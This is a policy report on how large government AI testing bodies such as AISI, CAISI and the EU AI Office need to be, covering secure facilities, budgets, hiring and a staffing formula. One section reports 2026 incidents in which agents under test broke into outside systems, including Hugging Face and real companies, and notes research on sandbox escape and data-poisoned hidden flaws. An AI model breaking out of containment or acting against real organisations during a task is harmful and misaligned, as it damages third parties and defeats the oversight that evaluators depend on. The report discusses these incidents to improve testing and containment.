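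Security is harder to provide than computing. The federation wants the core of the facility to meet Security Level 5 (SL-5), which RAND, a US research organisation, defined for protecting model weights against the most capable states. The core would have no connection to outside networks. Researchers the federation cites say that no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, so building the core would take new research as well as construction.

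In the federation's timetable, security research and procurement start in the first six months, and construction starts after 12 to 18 months. The facility would therefore open at least a year and a half after the decision to build it, and probably later. Until then, the centre could use classified computing at the Energy Department's laboratories, which would also handle less sensitive work later.

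The federation estimates that setting up the whole centre would cost $155 million to $275 million. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, 512 chips would cost about $26 million. That is a small part of the total, so an agency would save little by buying fewer chips.

A government copy of the weights may need SL-5 security even if the developer keeps the original somewhere less secure. Thieves could still steal the weights from the developer, but a second copy gives them another target, and the government site would also hold secret test questions. A government that cannot meet SL-5 should probably leave the weights with the developer.

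### Testing on the developer's premises

Evaluators can avoid making a second copy of the model by working at the developer's site. The company's engineers can solve technical problems quickly there, and evaluators may see unfinished models long before release. Several developers have promised outsiders this kind of access, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). California's governor appointed experts to advise on whether to require it, Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports.

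The arrangement reduces evaluators' independence. The company controls the machines, so it may be able to see the test questions and train later models on them. Evaluators also have to trust that the model they test is the one the company will release. They cannot bring classified questions unless the site and its staff have the necessary clearances. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to share the company's views.

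AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and publish their methods and the terms of their access. It also calls for each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. Government employees would meet the letter's conditions on payment and ownership without much difficulty. Editorial control is harder to guarantee when a company can ask evaluators to leave, so on-site testing works best when evaluators have a legal right to stay.

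A government could sensibly run routine tests remotely, examine models' internal workings on the developer's premises, and keep its own facility for tests that involve state secrets. It could then start with a small facility and enlarge it if testing on developers' premises proved unsatisfactory.

### Keeping a model inside its test

Evaluators need to contain a model wherever it runs. Agents use tools and run code, so evaluators run agents' actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agents can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the institute's software for this. The model can stay on the developer's servers while its commands run in a sandbox on the evaluator's machines.

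Several sandboxes and test networks failed to keep agents away from outside systems in 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and also reached other outside systems during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during hacking tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. Irregular, a private testing firm, explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a company name it had invented for a test turned out to match a real one.

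AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It has found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

None of AISI's agents escaped its sandbox. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure their full abilities, which was common practice. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had gone unnoticed for three days because nobody had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation.

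These incidents suggest that testing on developers' premises is not safer in every respect. It prevents one kind of theft, but OpenAI's agent started from OpenAI's own test environment. The incidents also show that containment matters most for model versions with reduced safeguards, which evaluators need for good measurements.

After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after several of its teams worked on security with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the example agency with 21 full evaluations a year stopped for two months, it would fall three or four evaluations behind.

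Some of the security work must be repeated for every test. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access, controls their connections more tightly and monitors evaluations as they run. It also checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route, because several of the July runs had faulty instructions. If this takes two people one to two weeks per full evaluation, it would add 2 to 4 person-weeks to each, or 42 to 84 a year for the example agency, which is one or two full-time jobs. Security also makes new tests slower to build. The Straits Times reported that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network that the two OpenAI models completed.

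Automation may reduce this work. AISI has published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and has used frontier models to look for faulty settings on its research platform. Testing models without internet access would take even less work, but real attackers have internet access, so the results might understate how dangerous a model is.

### Which costs grow with the number of models

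Some of a testing body's costs depend mainly on how many developers it deals with, so it does not have to pay for all of this again each time a law covers another model.

| Paid for once, then maintained | Grows with each developer | Grows with each model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure facility and its chips | Access agreement and legal terms | Version with reduced safeguards |
| Sandbox and monitoring software | Secure connection to the developer's systems | Set-up, and hosting where necessary |
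| Security procedures and staff clearances | Clearances for the developer's staff who see secret results | Containment checks and live monitoring |

The facility could handle many more models before it had to expand. If each of the 21 full evaluations needed a hosted model for three weeks, the agency would host 1.2 models at a time on average, and in practice most evaluations would not use the facility. Even hosting four models the size of Kimi K3 at once would take 140 chips, slightly more than the low estimate for a cluster.

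The work of arranging access with each developer should also grow slowly as more models are covered, because a few companies build most frontier models. But each agreement can take months, and bringing in a new developer takes as much work for one model as for ten. Lowering the threshold to cover models from many small companies would therefore add more of this work than covering the same number of extra models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

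Governments outside the US have sometimes had to do separate work to get access to each model. Neither AISI nor ENISA, for example, received Mythos 5.1 at its release. A British or European agency should plan to have staff who keep negotiating access after the agreement is signed, and should plan for some models to arrive late or not at all.

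## The staff and budgets of existing bodies

A testing body must pay its evaluators, engineers, security staff and access negotiators from one budget, and the budgets of the three main bodies differ widely. None of the three publishes its staffing, budget and output together, so the figures in the table come from different dates.

| | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | No official figure, probably 30–40 (estimate for 2026) | Over 40 (June 2026) |
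| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025) | No official figure | Most of the unit (June 2026) |
| Budget | £66 million in 2025/26, £60 million in 2026/27 | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan (fiscal 2026) | No separate figure; €46.5 million for the whole AI Office (2025, period unclear) |
| Completed work | More than 30 models (December 2025) | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | No published figure |

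AISI's budget is the best documented. DSIT (2025), the UK's science department, planned £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four. The department says the lower amount will maintain current operations, although it is a 9% cut even before inflation. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but it did not say over how many years. If AISI spends the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

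AISI's staff figure dates from August 2025, when it said it employed around 250 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models. DSIT repeated that number in its annual report for 2025–26, but the count is out of date because AISI has since tested at least Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of GPT-6.

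CAISI's budget is small enough for one loan to raise it by half. The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that it also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, including an existing base of $11 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

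Outsiders have to estimate how many people work at the centre. NIST lists 93 posts, equal to 82 full-time employees, for all of its AI work, but that work has about five times the centre's budget. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, and AISI's budget for 2025/26 is almost exactly the same amount per head. At that rate, a budget of $10 million to $15 million pays for 29 to 43 people. The true number could be higher if other organisations pay some of the centre's staff.

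The official count of more than 40 evaluations comes from NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### Why the reported figures disagree

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the British budget at about eight times the American one. Both ratios fit the official figures. At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million, £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million is about $80 million, or 8 times $10 million. The figures in Mint's *AI oversight*, £66 million and $10 million, would give a ratio of almost nine.

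The higher ratio of eight is the better one to use now because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended in September. The ratio will change again if AISI starts to spend its extra £120 million or Congress grants the $27 million request.

Transformer also says AISI has more than three times the centre's staff. That would be about right if the comparison were with the 82 full-time employees working on AI across NIST. If CAISI has 29 to 43 people, AISI is six to nine times its size.

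The Next Web reported in July that the EU unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. A month earlier, the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, had told the European Parliament in a written answer that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit (quoted in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The official figure is probably more reliable, although a few people may have left in between, or the two counts may treat contract staff differently.

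The AI Office's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance both work on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts their combined staff at 71. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027, between 5 and 17 months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

### Evaluations per employee

AISI has tested 30 models since it was founded and has 90 technical staff, or one model for every three people. If CAISI has 35 staff, its 40 evaluations are slightly more than one per person, even counting all the staff as technical. CAISI would then look more than three times as productive as AISI. The AI Office has not published a count to compare.

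This ratio is a weak measure of efficiency. AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations, so two tests of one model may add one to the British total and two to the American. CAISI's total also includes assessments of models that were already public. An assessment made up mostly of automated benchmarks counts the same as one that took weeks of work on a simulated network.

"Technical" is also a loose label. IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each member of support staff and says this is in line with AISI. But AISI reports 90 technical staff and 160 others, so the figures are consistent only if IFP counts most of the policy staff as technical.

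Research is probably the largest distortion. AISI calls itself a research organisation, and much of its technical staff's work is not testing particular models. In 2025, besides the persuasion study, they worked with Anthropic on how small amounts of corrupted data can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and with the security company Grey Swan on an exercise that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. They also built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, maintained software that other testers use, and helped run crisis exercises for government departments.

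The earlier estimate of 18 to 50 person-weeks per full evaluation gives a rough idea of how much time testing leaves for other work. If AISI's technical staff averaged 50 over two years, as the institute grew from a small team to 90, and each worked 45 weeks a year, they had 4,500 person-weeks in total. Thirty full evaluations would have taken 540 to 1,500 person-weeks, or between about an eighth and a third of that time. The average of 50 is a guess, and AISI tested some models more than once, but testing would still have taken less than half the time if the true total were somewhat higher.

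A government that matched AISI's headcount should therefore not expect as many tests as 90 full-time testers could run. AISI could test more models by doing less research, but probably only for a year or two, because its new test suites and methods come from that research.

Spending and published output are also only loosely connected at CAISSI. NIST set a target of four published reports on frontier models in 2027 on the existing budget, or eight with the increase, which would grow the budget about two and a half times. But the increase would also pay for tests that the centre never publishes. Only about a third of the increase would go on salaries and benefits, and most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and services.

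### Why posts stay empty

The most obvious obstacle is pay. Transformer found AI Office vacancies paying $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. NIST planned to pay almost all the specialists in its 2027 request either $143,913 or $169,279. IFP puts the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington at $195,200, less than a fifth of a million-dollar package, although agencies have special powers to pay senior researchers more.

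Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. But all three bodies have hired people who could have worked there. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at the American centre, and the AI Office's safety unit hired Simon Möller from Google. These people presumably gave up a lot of money because they thought the work mattered. A quick offer and a stable job with some influence would probably attract more people like them than another $20,000 would.

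The AI Office takes several months to hire, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Politis reported in August 2026 that the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate had the job. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, but six months later Virkkunen put it at just over 140.

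The US is currently short of posts as much as candidates. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, including those for hacking, chemistry and biology, and frontier models, and none is hiring. NIST, the parent agency, had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, mostly through voluntary departures, according to one of its budget presentations. The 2027 request would add 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST assumed that these posts would be vacant for an average of a quarter of the first year, so they would provide only 25 people's worth of work. Any plan that counts a new post as a full year of testing in its first year will overestimate capacity.

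Nationality rules further limit whom these bodies can hire. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI talent at the think tank Interface, says that very few AI experts are European nationals and that many of them move to the US or to other European cities. CAISI requires staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco and to be US citizens, which excludes the many foreign researchers at American AI companies.

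Staff who run classified tests also need a security clearance. Getting one can add months to hiring and is harder for people with close ties abroad. An agency can limit the problem by clearing only the staff who handle secrets and letting the others start on unclassified work.

### What AISI gained from freer rules

AISI avoided many of these restrictions. It can pay more than the civil service usually does, and it advertises many technical jobs as open to nearly all nationalities. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI reached about 250 staff less than two years after its launch. The AI Office grew to half that size in a similar time, but the gap in technical staff was probably wider. The AI Office recruited 27 people in its two rounds of specialist hiring in 2024.

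Freer rules are one plausible cause of this difference. AISI also started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports for the AI Office. It is in London, where many AI researchers live. It had no law to enforce, so it could devote more of its posts to research, which technical people may prefer to compliance work. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, so some of AISI's success may have come at the AI Office's expense.

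An office that can fine companies needs the trust of 27 governments, and the European rules help by giving it staff from many countries. This matters much more for the officials who decide on penalties than for the engineers who run the tests, so the Commission could keep its usual rules for the officials and relax them for the engineers without losing much legitimacy. CAISSI and AISI's chair both describe their organizations as startups within government, but CAISSI has kept a citizenship rule, while AISI has none for many roles.

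### Borrowing people

Temporary posts are another way round slow hiring and low pay. Kratsios wants the American centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. One of the centre's teams has no vacancies but still takes part in a research associateship programme with the National Academies. Other agencies can lend staff without charge, and federal law also allows universities and some other outside bodies to lend staff.

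IFP calls staff loans piecemeal and thinks they could not sustain even a minimal version of the centre. Loans seem best suited to tasks with a clear end. For example, a biologist could spend six months on a new set of questions. Elicitation and attacks on safeguards depend more on experience with earlier models, which the agency loses when the person leaves. The agency also loses a quarter of a one-year loan if the person spends the first three months on clearance and training.

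People from AI companies have the most relevant experience but also the worst conflicts of interest. A secondee who expects to return to a developer has a reason to test its models leniently and might learn about a rival's unreleased ones. Barring secondees from work on their own employer's models solves only part of this, because someone who holds shares in one developer can also gain when the government delays another's model. The agency could require such staff to sell their shares and wait before returning to the industry, but each condition makes a badly paid job less attractive.

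The American centre's most public dispute of this kind was over a former employee of an AI company rather than a secondee. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected researcher, as director after four days. It had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute.

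Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the motive here is concern about conflicts of interest or a political grudge. Disqualifying anyone who has worked for a frontier developer would rule out Christiano at the American centre and Irving at AISI. Rules published in advance on which shares staff may hold and which models they may test would address the actual conflict and be harder for officials to apply selectively.

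### Why staff alone do not give influence

The American centre has had little influence despite having skilled staff. Transformer says the centre's technical staff are widely considered among the strongest in Washington. They seem to have tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 days before the administration forced the models offline in June 2026. Transformer concludes that the test results had little effect on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and others with access to the president. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on the centre's findings.

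This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the centre's results for these models are not public, so officials may have used the results more than outsiders can see. But other events in the same months also suggest that the centre had little influence. In May the Commerce Department removed details of three testing agreements from its website without explanation. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and left the centre out, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned that month without a public explanation. The director of NIST has run the centre since then, and in November it still had no permanent head.

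The administration also told the centre in June to stop publishing its model assessments. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) on 30 June raised the matter with the White House, and by August members of Congress were asking for the reason. The GLM-5.2 assessment nevertheless came out in July, and in November it was the newest item on the centre's page at NIST. In October the company Scale published a benchmark for dangerous chemistry that it had made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

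Even so, the order took away one of the centre's few sources of influence. An agency that cannot block a release can still affect it if customers, legislators and other governments read its results. A few months before the order, the administration had asked Congress for $5 million for the centre's research and published evaluations. If the order stands, more money would pay for more testing but would not help the public judge American models.

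AISI has no power over developers either, but its work is more visible. In their safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none, according to Transformer. This may understate the American contribution, because the centre can share findings privately. AISI is also well connected. Its chief technology officer, Leung, has served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it got an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. AISI still lost access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026, so its influence in Britain offers only limited protection for its access to foreign models.

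CAISI may now get closer to power in a similar way. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. By November the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

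Supporters think this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, since the centre's results had little effect while it was outside the group that made the decisions. Kratsios has also said publicly that the centre needs more resources, though its budget had not changed by November. But three people would be close to a tenth of the staff, and if they spend their time advising the White House, the centre will have fewer senior people to direct its tests.

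Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress results to suit politics or the AI industry. The White House has already removed one director, and the administration has stopped most publication. The British case suggests that a testing body can work close to political leaders without this happening. AISI is moving to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and has continued to publish unfavourable results about American models, though it has less reason than CAISSI to protect American companies.

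The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes that Congress give the centre legal authority, more money and some leverage over other agencies, partly to protect its work from political turnover. A statute could also require the centre to publish its results except where they contain secrets. The White House could then keep close ties to the centre without deciding which results the public sees.

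## Calculating how large a testing body must be

Neither AISI nor the American testing centre has published a calculation that links its size to the number of models it expects to test. A simple formula can provide the link:

staff = F + N × [q × e + (1 − q) × r] / w

- F is the number of staff the body needs whatever its caseload, for instance to build tests and negotiate access.
- N is the number of tests a year.
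- q is the share of those tests that are full evaluations.
- e is the number of person-weeks a full evaluation takes.
- r is the number of person-weeks a screening test takes.
- w is the number of weeks a year that one evaluator spends on testing.

The expression in square brackets is the average work per test. Multiplying it by N gives the year's testing work in person-weeks, and dividing that by w gives the number of people needed.

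Suppose, for illustration, that F is 60, e is 60, r is 6 and w is 31.5. The value of w assumes a working year of 45 weeks, of which evaluators spend 70% on tests and the rest on training, meetings and other duties. Fifteen full evaluations a year take 900 person-weeks, which requires about 29 evaluators and brings the body's total staff to 89. Eighty full evaluations take 4,800 person-weeks, which requires about 152 evaluators and a total staff of 212.

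If the body tests 80 models but evaluates only a fifth of them in full, it runs 16 full evaluations and 64 screening tests. These take 1,344 person-weeks, so the total falls to 103 people. The body then covers more than five times as many models as the 15-model body with only 16% more staff. This staff estimate is slightly low, because the body would normally screen the 16 models as well before evaluating them in full, which would take about three more people.

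For the example agency with 60 screening tests and 21 full evaluations a year, N is 81 and q is about 26%. With the same values, the agency needs 111 people.

The 60 fixed staff might consist of 9 people who renew the test suites, 20 who research testing methods, 10 who look after software and security, 6 who arrange access, 6 who write reports and brief other parts of government, and 9 managers and support staff. The first figure follows from the earlier guess that a suite has 70 tasks and each takes a person-week to build, so replacing four suites every year takes 280 person-weeks. The other five figures are assumptions, and a government could reasonably choose very different ones.

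### Better values for the inputs

An e of 60 is probably too high. The estimate based on AISI's published durations was 18 to 50 person-weeks, and tighter security adds 2 to 4, giving a range of 20 to 54 with a midpoint of 37. The estimate for a screening test was 1 to 4 person-weeks, with a midpoint of 2.5. These ranges still depend on assumed team sizes, but they are better supported than the illustrative values. At the midpoints, 15 full evaluations need 78 people, 80 full evaluations need 154, and 80 models with a fifth evaluated in full need 84. The example agency needs 89.

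No testing body publishes a value for w. AISI's technical staff seem to spend between an eighth and a third of their time on testing, but that share is a poor guide to w, because most of their remaining time goes to research, which the formula counts under F.

F is even harder to estimate, because the values implied by existing bodies differ widely. The American centre has 30 to 40 people in total, so a body can evidently run with far fewer than 60 fixed staff if it does little research and borrows tests from others. AISI has tested about 15 models a year. By the formula, that work would take 18 to 29 people, which leaves more than 200 of its staff as fixed. AISI does a great deal besides testing particular models, so this number does not imply that it is inefficient. F mostly reflects what a government wants its institute to do.

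The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their illustrative values. Every model is evaluated in full unless otherwise noted in the row. The upper value for F comes from a budget estimate by the think tank IFP, examined below, which implies about 146 staff with duties other than monitoring AI and running tests.

| Input changed | Range | Staff for 15 tests | Staff for 80 tests |
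|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89 | 212 |
| Fixed staff (F) | 30 to 150 | 59 to 179 | 182 to 302 |
| Work per full evaluation (e) | 20 to 54 person-weeks | 70 to 86 | 111 to 197 |
| Testing weeks per evaluator (w) | 40.5 down to 22.5 | 82 to 100 | 179 to 273 |
| Share evaluated in full (q) | 20% to 100% | 68 to 89 | 103 to 212 |

For a body that runs 15 tests a year, the number of fixed staff (F) matters far more than any other input. A government that wants a small institute should therefore debate how much research it needs before it debates the length of each test. At 80 tests, F still has the widest range, but the share of models evaluated in full matters nearly as much, and the inputs that describe testing work multiply one another. If all 80 evaluations take 54 person-weeks each and evaluators have only 22.5 weeks a year for them, the body needs 252 people, including 60 fixed staff.

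The length of a screening test has comparatively little effect on how many staff the body needs. When the body screens four fifths of 80 models, increasing r from 1 person-week to 6 adds only ten people. This is a good reason to make screening tests more thorough, since a few extra days of elicitation would be worth the extra staff time if they stopped the body from passing a dangerous model.

The number of tests is also uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the number of new models covered by a relative threshold in 2028 is 7 to 35. If the body evaluated each model once in full, it would need between 73 and 127 people on the illustrative values, and testing later versions would add to both figures.

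All of these totals exclude vacant posts. A body with a tenth of its posts vacant would need about 236 posts to have 212 people at work. New recruits also take time to become useful.

### Allowing for peaks

The formula uses yearly totals, so it assumes that a body can spread its tests evenly over the year. But developers decide when models are ready, and a law may give evaluators only 30 days to test each one. A body with enough staff on average can still have too few people in a busy month.

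Suppose that each full evaluation occupies a team of 15 people for four weeks, the same 60 person-weeks as before, and that models arrive at random and independently of one another. With 15 models a year, an average of 1.15 evaluations would be under way at any time (15 × 4 ÷ 52). The actual number would vary around that average according to the Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random arrivals. About 32% of the time no evaluations would be under way, and about 36% of the time there would be one, but occasionally there would be four or more.

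About 97% of the time, no more than three models need an evaluation at once, so three teams are enough. The table shows how many teams it takes to meet demand at least 97% of the time at other caseloads.

| Full evaluations a year | Average under way at once | Teams needed | Evaluations per team per year | Share of time a team is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2 | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| 21 | 1.6 | 4 | 5.3 | 40% |
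| 30 | 2.3 | 5 | 6 | 46% |
| 80 | 6.2 | 11 | 7.3 | 56% |
| 160 | 12.3 | 19 | 8.4 | 65% |

When the caseload grows 5.3-fold, from 15 to 80 evaluations a year, the number of teams needed grows only 3.7-fold, because random variation grows more slowly than the average. In a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average. At 15 evaluations a year, the standard deviation is 1.07, nearly as large as the average, so most of the capacity is there for peaks. At 80, it is 2.5, well under half the average. A larger body is also more likely to have one team finishing when another model arrives.

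Peaks in demand raise the staffing figures, particularly for a small body. For 15 evaluations a year, three teams need 45 people at work at all times, which takes 52 employees if each works 45 weeks a year. The formula gave only 29. For 80 evaluations a year, eleven teams need 191 employees, compared with 152 under the formula. Adding 60 fixed staff brings the totals to 112 and 251. Even these figures assume that evaluators put off training and other duties whenever all the teams are busy.

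A small body could probably avoid hiring the extra 23 people by moving its own researchers onto testing in busy weeks. This is an advantage of keeping research and testing in one institute, provided the researchers have enough recent practice to join an evaluation. The larger body would have to reassign 38 of its 60 fixed staff, and it could not take them all from research.

The testing body would also need fewer teams if developers could wait for tests to begin. If two teams handled 15 evaluations a year in order of arrival, the average wait would be about a week. With eight teams and 80 evaluations a year, it would be about three days. Some waits would be much longer, but a law that allowed a few weeks' flexibility could let the larger body operate with eight teams instead of 11.

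The assumption that releases are random and independent is doubtful. Rival companies have reasons to respond quickly to one another's launches, and outside events can make several tests due at the same time. For instance, when AISI regained access to new American models in September 2026, models from different developers could reach it at once.

If 80 models a year arrived in pairs, 11 teams would be enough only 91% of the time, and reaching 97% would take 14. If they arrived in groups of four, 11 teams would be enough 80% of the time, and reaching 97% would take 16, even though the yearly caseload is the same. A testing body can reduce the problem by asking developers for their release plans several months ahead, although developers often change these plans and may not want to reveal them.

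The calculation also treats teams as interchangeable. A body might have plenty of engineers but only three people who can judge whether a biology answer is dangerous. Those three would limit how much testing it could do, and adding another general team would not help. Clearances can have the same effect if only some staff may handle a developer's unreleased models. It would be sensible to repeat the peak calculation for each scarce skill, because random peaks in demand strain a group of three specialists proportionally more than a pool of 45 evaluators.

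### Proportional growth and the single good team

Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must keep expanding or change the threshold, but in these calculations the staff required grows more slowly than the number of models. With the illustrative values, a body that goes from 15 to 80 full evaluations a year needs 2.4 times the staff, and screening can almost eliminate the increase.

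However, proportional growth becomes a better approximation as the caseload gets larger. The 60 fixed staff are about two thirds of a body that runs 15 full evaluations a year, but just over a quarter of one that runs 80. Doubling the caseload from 80 to 160 would raise the total staff from 212 to 365, or by 72%. Each additional full evaluation a year takes about two more people, or 1.2 with the lower estimate of 37 person-weeks, and this number falls only if the evaluations get shorter. A law that required a full evaluation of every model and every later version would commit the government to nearly proportional growth.

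A more optimistic view is that one good team is enough, because the hard part is finding experts and building tests, and the same experts and tests can be used for many models. This is partly true, since a second model does not require a second test suite or secure facility, and a badly staffed body would not improve much by running more tests.

But one team of 15 people, spending four weeks on each model, can finish at most 11 models in a 45-week year, and only if the models arrive one after another. If models arrive at random, one team can meet demand 97% of the time for about three models a year, about 94% of the time for five (one for each of the five large American developers), and 68% of the time for 15. One team might therefore be enough for a government that wanted to test a single flagship model from each company, but not for one that also wanted to test later versions.

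Automation could make the optimistic view more accurate. If software set up and ran the tests and read the transcripts, a full evaluation might take as little as 13 person-weeks. Eighty evaluations would then need 33 evaluators, and the whole body would have 93 people. Models that are harder to elicit or better protected would need more work from the remaining experts, which could offset some of this reduction in staff.

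### What the American estimates contain

IFP estimates that the American centre would need $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a limited version. IFP listed the centre's tasks and estimated the staff needed for each, talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and comparing its results with the staffing of similar institutes.

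Its larger version spends $3.5 million (roughly 10 people) on bringing expertise into government, $24.6 million (70 people) on developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million (39 people) on monitoring AI and running evaluations, and $10.2 million (29 people) on sharing findings and working with industry and other countries. These headcounts come from dividing each sum by IFP's full cost of about $350,000 per employee, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's budget. IFP uses the same cost for every employee, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

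IFP then adds managers and support staff, plus 10% for other overheads. To the resulting sum it adds 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. The totals imply a staff of about 185 for the $84 million centre and 57 for the limited one. The limited version would run its main evaluations on new American and foreign models but leave out many secondary tasks.

The estimate does not account for the number of models. IFP says that the government must regularly assess "all models", open and closed, American and foreign, but its report does not give the number of models or the cost per test. The closest figure is the $13.7 million for monitoring and running evaluations. If all 39 people that would fund did nothing but full evaluations, they could complete about 33 a year at 37 person-weeks each, or 20 at 60 person-weeks each. They would complete fewer in practice because they would also study foreign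 adoption of AI and work with the intelligence agencies.

This would cover the 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP that Kumar and Manning's medians give for 2026, but probably not the 34 they give for 2028. IFP's budget may therefore be adequate at first but fall short within two years, even if all its cost assumptions are right.

IFP's assumption that most evaluation suites will last for many years before they need major updates looks too optimistic. At the recent pace of progress, a suite of hard tasks may last little more than a year. IFP suggests hiring many engineers early and moving them to other work, such as running the tests, once the first suites are finished. If suites need replacing that often, the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards could not move, and the centre would have to hire others as the number of tests grew.

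Setting the computing budget at 8% of staff costs raises a similar problem. That gives the larger centre about $5.7 million a year, which is generous at present. At $18,000 per suite, which is what AISI's hacking tasks would cost at Claude Mythos Preview's price, running four suites on each of 21 models would cost about $1.5 million. But if each attempt needed three times as many tokens every year and prices stayed the same, the bill would approach $14 million after two years. Falling prices should offset part of that increase, perhaps most of it. A fixed percentage of staff costs would still not account for the change, because staff costs do not rise when models work for longer.

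IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same share of its government budget as the UK does. This shows that the US could afford far more than it spends, but it is less useful for deciding how large the centre should be, because testing a model takes no more work in a country with a larger government.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a bigger organisation, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a running cost of $67 million to $155 million a year, besides the set-up cost described earlier. Policy and support staff would make up 25% to 35% of the total, so the centre would have 107 to 231 people in all. The annual cost would be more than $600,000 per person, compared with about $450,000 for IFP's larger centre. Secure computing may explain much of the difference, though the memo's text does not break down the cost per person.

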